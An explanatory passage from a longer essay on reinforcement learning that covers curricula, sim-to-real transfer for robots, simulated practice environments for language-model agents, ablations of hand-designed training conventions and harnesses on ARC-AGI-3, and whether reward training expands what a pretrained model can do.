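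*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses a simpler method that needs no designer network. For each level the agent has played, the software records the difference between the agent's predicted return and the actual return. It replays the levels with the largest errors most often, since the agent probably has most to learn there. It also returns to levels it has not used for a while, because their recorded errors are out of date. On Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, combining this method with an earlier one raised scores on unseen levels by 76% over standard reinforcement learning.

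Both methods can choose only among levels that their generators can produce. Procgen's unseen levels come from the same games as its training levels, so good results show that an agent can handle new layouts but not that it can handle new kinds of problems. The XLand agent trained on a far wider range of tasks, but it still fell into a chasm because no training world had contained one.

### Robots that learn in simulators

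A physical robot can practise only in real time and can break, so developers often train policies in a physics simulator, which can run thousands of simulated robots at once. The policy usually performs worse on the real robot, a loss researchers call the sim-to-real gap. It arises because the simulator models friction, motor delays or the appearance of objects slightly inaccurately, and the policy comes to depend on those errors.

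One remedy is to measure the real robot more carefully. Another is domain randomisation, which varies the uncertain properties widely enough during training that the real world falls within the range. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting to locate objects. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, although none of its training images looked realistic.

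OpenAI used a more elaborate form of this idea in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). A standard algorithm computed which faces to turn, and a neural network learned to turn them with a five-fingered hand. The policy fails on the real hand if designers vary the simulator too little, but it never learns to handle the cube if they vary the simulator too much at the start.

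OpenAI's solution, automatic domain randomisation, uses the amount of variation as a curriculum. Each property, such as the size of the cube or the friction of the fingers, starts with a single value. In some training attempts, the software sets one property to the edge of its current range and records how well the hand does. It widens the range if the average result there is good enough and narrows it if the result is poor. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to a particular hand and cube during an attempt.

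Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand then solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble needed 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it needed 26, the most that any scramble can require. These figures come from only ten trials, with a cube that had built-in sensors to measure the angles of its faces. The hand also coped to some extent with disturbances absent from the simulator, such as a rubber glove or two fingers tied together. These results are good evidence that skill can transfer from a simulator that doesn't match reality closely. They are also evidence that transfer can require a lot of simulated training and still be unreliable for delicate tasks.

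Walking has transferred much better. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues found that a four-legged robot's motors were the hardest part to simulate. They trained a network on recordings of the real motors to predict how they behave, then put that network into the simulator. A year later, in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a robot in simulation on rigid ground of varying shapes. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water, none of which the simulator had included. The policy had learned to recover when the robot's feet slipped or sank further than expected, which helped on all of these surfaces.

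Since then, training has become much faster. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained two-legged robots to walk in a similar time on one graphics processor, again with heavy randomisation.

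More athletic movements still need real data. In *ASAP* (2025), He, Gao and colleagues trained a humanoid in simulation to copy human movements, then ran the policy on the real robot and recorded where the results differed from the simulation. They trained a second network to correct the simulator, then trained the policy further in the corrected version. *Physical AI* reports that simulation has been less dominant for handling objects, where human demonstrations have sometimes worked better. Walking depends mainly on the robot's own body and the ground, while a robot in a kitchen must also handle sponges, wet glass and tangled cables, which are much harder to simulate.

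### Practice worlds for language-model agents

An agent that changes flight bookings needs a booking system to practise on, and airlines are unlikely to offer theirs. Developers who regard environments as the scarce input have tried two substitutes. A language model can either write a program that behaves like the system or generate the system's responses itself.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated environments as programs. A language model proposes an environment, such as an online shop or a file store, and writes code for its data, rules and tools. A second model calls the tools in different ways, including wrong ones, while a third inspects the code and the results. The software keeps the environment if at least 85 of 100 such checks pass. This produced 191 environments, averaging about 19 tools each, and about 7,000 tasks.

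The program also makes the reward easy to compute. For each task, a language model writes small tests that check the environment's data after the agent has finished. If a task requires the agent to cancel an order, issue a refund and notify the customer, and the agent does only two of these, it earns two thirds of the reward. The tests don't depend on which tools the agent used or in what order.

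Song and colleagues first trained models to imitate a larger model's work in these environments, then trained them with reinforcement learning. On three sets of tool-use tasks from other developers, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 28.9% to 41.9%, from 38.2% to 44.8% and from 60.0% to 72.5%. Reinforcement learning alone raised the first score to 37.6%, so imitation accounted for some of the gain. The model improved least on the test with the most complicated rules.

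Song and colleagues also checked whether the agents had improved only because the practice environments resembled the tests. They ranked the environments by similarity to one test and trained separate models on the most and least similar halves. Both models improved by about the same amount, which suggests they had learned general habits of using tools. Building an environment cost about $1 and a task about 6 cents, so the whole collection would cost roughly $640. But the environments leave out slow responses, network faults and the errors typical of real systems, and the method doesn't suit open-ended settings such as web search.

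In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on tools that had no programs behind them, only names and descriptions. A freely available 8-billion-parameter model writes the tasks, plays the user, invents the tools' responses and scores the result. The researchers argue that this is enough to teach many skills. An agent that learns to look up the weather has to choose the right tool, give it the right city and date, and read the answer correctly, and it can learn all this even if the forecast is false.

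The TRUSTEE method also includes a curriculum. When a batch of attempts has an average reward above 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, the next batch becomes harder, with more tools, vaguer requests, less expert users or stricter scoring. When the average falls below zero, the next batch becomes easier.

Training with TRUSTEE raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's score on a set of multi-turn tasks from 39.9% to 46.4%, even though the simulator was the same model as the untrained agent. Training the agent in EnvScaler's programs raised its score to 44.5% and took 170 hours, compared with 30 for TRUSTEE. TRUSTEE scored higher than EnvScaler on all six sets of tasks with this agent, but EnvScaler scored higher on four of the six with a 4-billion-parameter agent. The curriculum seems to matter, because agents that practised only on the hardest tasks, with every difficulty setting at its maximum, reached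 just 41.5%. When the researchers kept only the number of tools at its maximum, the score fell to 27.4%, well below the untrained agent's. There is no obvious reason why fixing one setting should do more damage than fixing them all, so these individual figures should be treated with some caution.

### Errors that the agent can't see

A language model simulating a tool can produce a convincing response without working out how the underlying data should have changed. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave seven leading language models 400 tool calls from program-based environments, along with the tool's code and the full data before each call. Each model had to predict the tool's response and the data after the call, and the researchers compared its predictions with the results of running the program.

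The models predicted the data correctly at least 99% of the time when a call left it unchanged, but only 10% to 23% of the time when a call changed something. They were right in 36% to 72% of cases with one change and in at most 4% with five. Accuracy rose slightly again for some larger updates, mostly because these repeated the same simple change many times.

The models predicted the response much better than they predicted the data, which is more troubling for training. In cases with three or more changes, four of the models still produced exactly the right response 50% to 64% of the time when they got the data wrong. Suppose an agent cancels an order and the simulated shop replies "order cancelled" but doesn't return the item to stock. The agent sees nothing wrong. If a later step depends on the stock level, the simulator may then penalise a correct action or reward a mistake.

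These figures probably overstate the problem for some uses. A prediction counted as wrong if any field differed, including times from the computer's clock, which a model can't predict. In the main tests, the models also answered without written reasoning. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct data before every call. Simulation is harder when the model must keep track of the data across a long conversation, because early mistakes can affect everything that follows.

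This helps explain how Tang and colleagues succeeded with such a weak simulator. Their tasks needed only one to three tool calls, so there was little data to track. The simulator's scores were a larger risk. In a separate test on tool calls with known answers, about 28% of the attempts it approved were wrong. EnvScaler's programs keep the data from one call to the next and compute the reward from it, which makes them a safer choice for long tasks, where many later steps depend on earlier changes.

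### Simulated search against live search

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes language models trained to imitate environments, using more than 10 million recorded interactions with real ones. The Qwen team used the larger of its two models to simulate environments for other agents to practice in, and compared simulated with real practice in web search.

The team built the simulated web from 1,000 fictional settings, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of consistent facts. One contained a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, with real brands but invented models. The software computed the right answer to each question from the database, and the simulator wrote search results and web pages to match. This has two advantages over imitating the real web. The agent has to search because it can't answer from memory, and it can't mistake the simulator's inventions for facts about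 the real world.

One agent practised in these fictional settings, and another, starting from the same model, practised with a live search engine. The team tested both on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with information from the real web. The score combines the share of the agent's entries that are right with the share of required entries it found.

| | Before training | Simulated search | Live search |
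|---|---|---|---|
| Score on WideSearch | 34.0% | 50.3% | 45.6% |
| Searches per task | About 5 | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |
| Full pages opened per task | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The last row suggests why simulated practice did better. The team had told the simulator to put only hints in its short search results and complete answers in the full pages, so the agent learned to open pages. Real search results often contain enough to answer a simple question, so the agent that trained on them learned to skip the pages, which left its tables less complete.

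The advantage of the agent trained with simulated search probably came from the design of the search results, not from the simulation itself. Live search results could be shortened in the same way, but the comparison doesn't include an agent trained on shortened live results. It also covers only the first 60 training steps and one size of agent. A larger agent rose from 70.1% to 74.0% with simulated search, but the team reports no live-search figure for it.

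In another experiment with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, simulated practice with software tools such as databases and file systems helped much more when the simulator had detailed instructions. Without them, the agent's score fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on one set of real tasks and rose from 21.5% to 24.6% on another. With them, the scores reached 36.1% and 33.8%. The instructions described the hidden data behind each task, the conditions for success and specific difficulties to introduce, such as occasional errors and incomplete results. They came from tasks that strong agents had already completed in real environments, so the method still needed some real experience.

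The quality of the simulator also mattered. The team generated 4,000 practice tasks for a general office assistant from a small number of real examples. The agent hardly improved with a general-purpose language model as the simulator, but it gained 4.3 points on one test and 7.1 on another with *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

The simulator is worst at imitating search. On the team's own test of how closely predictions match real responses, it scored 37.8 out of 100 for search and 68.5 for software engineering, although no other model did better at search. A language model is unlikely to guess what the live web contains today. In the fictional settings, the simulator had to be consistent with a database instead, and the search skills agents learned there still worked on the real web.

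### What has to match the real world

Li and colleagues identify four ways synthetic environments can fall short of real ones. They may respond incorrectly, be too easy, repeat a few patterns, or leave out features of real systems such as delays and changing interfaces. The experiments in robotics, games and tool use suggest that some of these shortcomings do more harm than others.

An environment must accurately simulate the consequences that later actions or the final reward depend on. For the four-legged robot, these came from the motors, and for a simulated shop, they involve orders and stock. It matters much less whether the weather forecast is true, the smartphone exists or the textures look realistic, as long as the agent's job is to find and use such information rather than already know it. If designers don't know a property exactly, they can often vary it during training.

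Designers can also make the task easier for a while, but the agent has to face the full difficulty before training ends. In Turing's Calendar Gym, agents' reported success fell from about 90% to about 40% without exact calendar identifiers. If finding the right calendar were a separate step before an unchanged scheduling task, a success rate of about $0.40 / 0.90 \approx 44\%$ on that step would explain the drop.

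A developer who trained and tested the agent only on requests that included a calendar identifier would see the higher success rate and conclude that the agent could manage calendars. But few people know their calendar's identifier, so most real requests would not include one. Making the simulated calendar more realistic in other ways, with better data or more accurate responses, would not reveal the problem.

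For the same reason, a good score in the practice world is weak evidence of transfer. Researchers got stronger evidence by testing the hunting agents in the original world, the walking robots on real ground and the search agents on the live web. Such tests need far fewer trials than training does, so they are often feasible even where training in the real setting is not.

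## What happens when hand-designed parts are removed

If Sutton is right that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back, designers should be able to remove it without losing much performance. DeepMind removed such knowledge between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but it changed several parts of the program at once, so the results don't show how much each part contributed. Other researchers have removed or replaced one part at a time and kept the rest the same.

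### Four conventions for Atari games

Most learning agents for Atari games use the same few conventions, which researchers chose because they work well on those games. Hessel and colleagues built a learned replacement for each of four conventions. They trained a fully learned agent on 57 games, with eight runs per game, and compared it with agents in which they either replaced one learned part with the usual convention or removed it.

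| Part | Usual convention | Learned replacement | Replacement compared with convention | Result with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of rewards | Clip each reward to between −1 and 1 | Rescale returns using their running average and spread | Clearly worse overall, better on several games | Very poor |
| Discount factor | One tuned value | Adjust the value during training | Slightly better | Very poor on most games |
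| Action repeats | Repeat every action four times | Let the agent choose, up to six times | Almost as good | Competitive for 100 million frames, then levelled off |
| Screen images | Shrink them, remove colour and stack the last four | Give full-size colour images to a network with a memory | Better | Not applicable |

Clipping caps each reward at 1 point so that the same training settings can be used across games. Without it, one game may award 1 point at a time and another 1,000, and larger rewards cause larger changes to the network, so the same settings rarely suit both. But clipping also changes the objective. Suppose an agent has time to hit either ten small targets worth 1 point each or one large target worth 50. The large target is the better choice, but after clipping it counts for only 1 point while the small targets still total 10, so training favours the small ones. If every reward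 is at least 1, an agent trained with clipping learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size.

The learned replacement, PopArt, keeps the order of the two choices. It tracks the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns, and the network predicts a rescaled value $n$, representing a return of $\mu + \sigma n$. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, an output of 2 means a return of 200. If the average later rises to 150 and the standard deviation to 100, the same output would mean 350. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same time, so the output becomes 0.5 and the prediction stays at 200.

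Clipping still gave better results overall. Hessel and colleagues suggest that collecting rewards often is a good strategy in many Atari games, so the distorted objective may have helped the agent learn. But in Centipede and several other games, clipping left the agent stuck with a worse policy.

A single tuned discount factor is a compromise between games that suit different planning horizons. When the discount factor was learned, the agent's effective planning horizon grew to nearly 1,000 steps or more in Robotank and Bank Heist, but shrank during training in Double Dunk. Agents trained without discounting did badly on most games, even though the researchers wanted to maximise the undiscounted score. Bowling was an exception, and the undiscounted agent there beat some of the best agents of the time.

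Hessel and colleagues then tested the fully learned agent and one with all the usual conventions on 28 simulated control tasks, without tuning either. They made only the changes the new tasks required, such as removing the layers that process images. The learned agent did much better on average and was rarely worse. On average, it also beat an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks.

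Clipping can't have distorted the objective here, because all the rewards in the new tasks were already between 0 and 1. The conventional agent's trouble must have had another cause, such as its fixed discount, its repeated actions or its lack of a memory. The comparison changed all of these together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Still, the result shows that conventions tuned for one set of problems can hurt performance on another.

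### Three simulated robots

Park and colleagues removed design choices without replacing them. They argue that most of the human work in robot learning goes into what they call environment shaping, which includes choosing the observations, actions, rewards, starting states and stopping rules. Practitioners often leave the learning algorithm at its default settings. A benchmark with these choices already made therefore leaves out much of the work needed for a new task.

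The researchers used three tasks from a popular collection of simulated robots. They trained a policy with all the human choices in place and others each with one choice removed, then tested every policy in an environment with none of the human choices. Higher scores are better, but each robot has its own scale.

| Training environment | Robotic hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
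| All human choices | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal state | 141,155 | Not listed | −2,516 |

No single choice was the most important for all three robots. The humanoid did worst with raw observations. The hand scored zero without the shaped reward, and also without early termination or varied starting states.

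Some of the design choices that mattered most look minor. The humanoid's actions are usually motor torques scaled by suitable factors, and without that scaling its score fell to 67. For the four-legged robot, designers express velocities relative to the robot's body, so walking forwards produces similar numbers whichever way the robot faces. In the raw simulator data, the numbers for the same movement change with the robot's direction, and many of the values included are ones the robot doesn't need.

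Removing a human choice sometimes helped. The hand's score more than tripled when it trained with a single goal instead of many. The test environment had none of the human choices, so it presumably used a single goal too, and the hand may have benefited from practising only what the test required. If so, the higher score doesn't mean that the hand became more capable in general. The four-legged robot, however, did far worse when it trained with a single goal.

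Early termination ends an attempt when the robot falls or drops the object, so that training time is not used on hopeless situations. Park and colleagues write that it significantly improved performance in all three tasks, but in their table the four-legged robot scored slightly worse with it (−45) than without it (−43). The table gives one figure for each condition and no measure of variation between runs, so the two-point difference is not evidence of harm either.

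### Choices that depend on one another

Removing one part at a time can mislead, because the value of each part depends on the others. Hessel and colleagues give the example of action repeats and discounting. Suppose an agent repeats each action four times and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision. A reward 400 frames away is 100 decisions away, so it keeps $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its value. Without repeats, it is 400 decisions away and keeps $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%. A designer who removed the repeats but kept the discount might conclude that repeats were essential, when part of the drop in performance came from discounting distant rewards too heavily.

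Park and colleagues looked for such effects by considering a designer who changes only one kind of choice at a time, such as the reward or the observations, and continues as long as a change helps. For each of the three robots, this search could get stuck at several combinations of choices that no single change would improve, even though a better combination existed. These combinations differed from one another in two to four kinds of choice. A designer who improves the reward, then the observations, then the actions can therefore miss a good design that requires changing two of them together.

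This also limited an attempt to automate the work. Eureka had used GPT-4 to write reward functions, and Park and colleagues had it design other parts of the four-legged robot's environment. A score of 1 meant the robot followed its commands perfectly.

| What Eureka designed | Eureka's score | Human design |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| Observations | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| Actions | 0.982 | 0.973 |
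| Reward and observations | 0.196 | 0.973 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 | 0.973 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code | 0.973 |

Eureka matched people when it designed any one part and people had already designed the others, but it did much worse when it had to design two parts together. It had the same budget for designing two parts as for one, although there were far more possible combinations to search. Eureka also used GPT-4, which is much weaker at programming than current models, so these scores are poor evidence of what automated design can do now.

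### A learning rule found by machine

In the experiments with Atari games and robots, people designed the learning algorithm. A Google DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) had a machine discover part of such an algorithm. Researchers normally write an equation that determines how an agent should change after each experience. In the team's system, DiscoRL, a neural network determines this instead.

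This "meta-network" starts with random weights, so its instructions are useless at first. A large population of agents uses it to learn, each in its own environment. The system measures how well the agents perform and calculates how to change the meta-network so that they would have learned better. Over many repetitions, the meta-network becomes a faster and stronger learning rule, which researchers can use to train new agents elsewhere.

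The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. In a human-designed algorithm, an agent might predict the return from each action because a researcher decided this would be useful. The predictions DiscoRL's agents learned to make contained information about large rewards some way ahead and about how varied the agents' future actions would be. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced a way to discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions.

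Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of unseen games. They then added those collections to the training set to discover a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat leading human-designed algorithms on several benchmarks and improved with more varied environments and more experience.

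This fits Sutton's argument well, because more computation and experience produced a better replacement for something experts had designed by hand. But people still chose the training environments and rewards, and built the system that improves the meta-network. DiscoRL therefore moves human design up one level, where the same work can serve many tasks.

### The software around a language model

Language-model agents depend on another hand-designed part, the harness, which is the software that determines what the model sees at each step, what it can remember and which tools it can use. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize foundation in September 2026, shows how much the harness can affect performance. ARC-AGI-3 is the foundation's set of unfamiliar puzzle games, whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored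 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

These scores measure efficiency as well as success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, divides the number of actions a person needs for a level by the number the agent needs, and squares the result. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level. An upper limit stops one unusually quick solution from dominating the score, and later levels count for more.

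The Standard harness shows the model a record of the game and the model's visible replies, but discards the model's private reasoning after every move. It also drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own tools to keep the reasoning and to replace old turns with a summary. Neither harness tells the model how to play the games.

The two headline scores used different amounts of reasoning. At the same maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $17,300 compared with $26,100. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out another confusion in news coverage, which often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's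 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness.

Sol had shown a similar effect that summer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and summarising old turns raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also produced roughly one-sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so they are not trained to work without it. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

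In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate the causes by changing one part of the harness at a time. He tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games. One part he changed was a sentence in the instructions that invited the model to write notes for later use.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
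| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

As with the robots, the parts seem to depend on one another. Removing the invitation to make notes lowered the score by 27 points when the model could not see its earlier reasoning, but a model that kept its reasoning did well without the invitation. The exact figures are uncertain because each average uses only one run per game and Lencevicius chose games where the Provider Adapter was known to help. Two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58 and 18. Using a different run for one game would raise the 36.3 average to 49.7.

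He found a much clearer result in an artificial memory test that required a model to use a fact from earlier in a task. With the full record, the model answered correctly in all 200 cases. When the harness dropped old turns, the model was still right every time if it could look the fact up again, but it was right in only 15 cases if it could not, about what guessing would achieve. Dropping old turns is therefore most harmful when an agent has seen something only once or worked it out for itself, as it must with the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game.

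### General and specialised harnesses

A harness can also contain advice for particular games, which is closer to the built-in knowledge Sutton warns about. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which researchers built harnesses after seeing only three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize keeps specialised harnesses off its official leaderboard because a high score might reflect the designer's intelligence more than the model's.

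Models can now write harnesses themselves, but they have trouble improving them. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build a harness from a minimal starting point, play five games with it and revise the code twice. They repeated this 27 times with various models and tested every version on 20 other games. The harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect. On average, the two revisions added 8.4 points on the five practice games but only 2.8 on the others, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4.

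The models had partly tuned their harnesses to the games they could see, as human designers do. They also never chose to keep an earlier version. If the researchers had picked whichever version did best on the practice games, the average gain on the other games would have been 4.5 points. Two revisions are not many, and automatic improvement may work better when an agent gets more feedback. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from harnesses that change in response to repeated feedback from the games.

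Harnesses built with human guidance have reached 100% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, so good designs exist. But their builders could study those games, and even a program that replays recorded human moves gets 100% on them.

### Does scale make design redundant?

The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim that scale makes specialised design less necessary. On Atari, general learned methods could replace three of four hand-designed conventions with little or no loss, and the learned methods worked better than the conventions on new tasks. But deleting a convention without replacing it often failed, because agents still needed some way to handle rewards of different sizes and to limit how far ahead they looked. People designed the methods that let agents learn to do this.

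The robot experiments are weaker evidence against Sutton than the zeros in their results suggest, because his claim is about what happens as computation grows. Park and colleagues did not test whether the failed policies would have succeeded with much longer training. It might have helped the humanoid, which already earned most of its score with a sparse reward. But a robotic hand that never earns a reward could be like the learner facing the silent lock, which may fail even with a thousand times as many attempts.

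Astra's results give some support to both sides. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% on private games, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% on the easier public games with its reasoning retained. A better model therefore helped more than a better harness. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment as well as to large-scale work, so the improvement isn't purely an effect of scale. Astra also still needed a good harness. At the same reasoning setting, it scored about 36 points lower when the harness discarded its reasoning and its oldest turns.

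## Do language-model agents owe their skills to pretraining or to reward?

OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's performance to both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, because hardly anyone can afford to train such a model again without one of them. Researchers instead compare which problems smaller models can solve before and after reinforcement learning.

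### Learning from checked answers

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns verifiable rewards into changes to the model as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group and calculates an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

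4. Training makes the word pieces in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A rule known as clipping stops pushing a word piece once its probability has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round. Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so the advantages are

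$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

for right and wrong answers. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to about 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing about how to solve the problem.

This is why the starting model matters. If it has a 10% chance of getting a question right, 57% of groups of eight answers contain at least one right answer. At 1%, about 8% do, and at one in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 does. In a guide to training agents, NVIDIA similarly advises developers that reinforcement learning works best when a model can already do the right thing sometimes but not reliably.

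### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025, later published in *Nature*) describes the best-known test of how far reward can take a pretrained model. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text, and skipped the usual step of training it to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning before its answer, then rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format. Training took 10,400 updates. Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

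The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its score to 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. DeepSeek had avoided human examples at this stage because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and false starts.

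However, R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also weaker at writing and general questions. So DeepSeek added examples when it trained R1, mainly to make the model more pleasant to use. The first few thousand began as correct solutions from R1-Zero. People rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then alternated between reward training and imitation, and added rewards for staying in one language and for answers that a reward model scored as helpful and safe.

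| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Base model after imitating the first examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reward training | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After imitating a wider set of examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

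The examples made R1 much better at following instructions, but they didn't make it clearly better at mathematics. After imitating the first set, the model was 19 points behind R1-Zero on the AIME, and most of the recovery came from reward training. The final R1 was still about 9 points behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad.

R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can become very good at competition mathematics without a separate set of human demonstrations, but not that reward can do this without human data. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this training let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. At a success rate of 15.6%, about 93%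 of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one right answer, so R1-Zero had plenty to learn from at the start.

### What the base model can do in many attempts

If reward training mostly selects among solutions the base model can already produce, the base model should be able to match the trained one when it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has a

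$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 92\%$$

chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, its success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

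Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and images, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Over one training run, the score on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to be the cause.

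*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result from a more recent test. Reward training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points when the model had one attempt, but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% when it had 64 attempts. The chapter concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, which is a strong claim to base on one model and a difference of about 3 points.

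Imitation had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and it did better than its base model however many attempts the two were given. Imitation can therefore give a small model solutions it would hardly ever have found by itself. But R1 had acquired part of its skill through reward training, so this result doesn't show that imitation could have produced that skill without reward.

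One weakness of pass@k as a measure of ability is that more attempts give more chances for a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to problems that a model rarely got right. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 primary-school problems they checked and five of the six AIME problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, so guessing probably isn't the main explanation.

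The measure is also a weak indicator of usefulness. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts helps only someone who can recognise the right answer and wait for it. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could write a correct solution to nearly any problem. Whether a problem is "beyond" the base model therefore depends on how many attempts the researchers allow.

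### Problems the base model never solves

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites evidence that longer training can. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) extended the range of two-dimensional letter puzzles a model could solve. The gain came on puzzles the base model did badly on, where it had little skill for training to sharpen.

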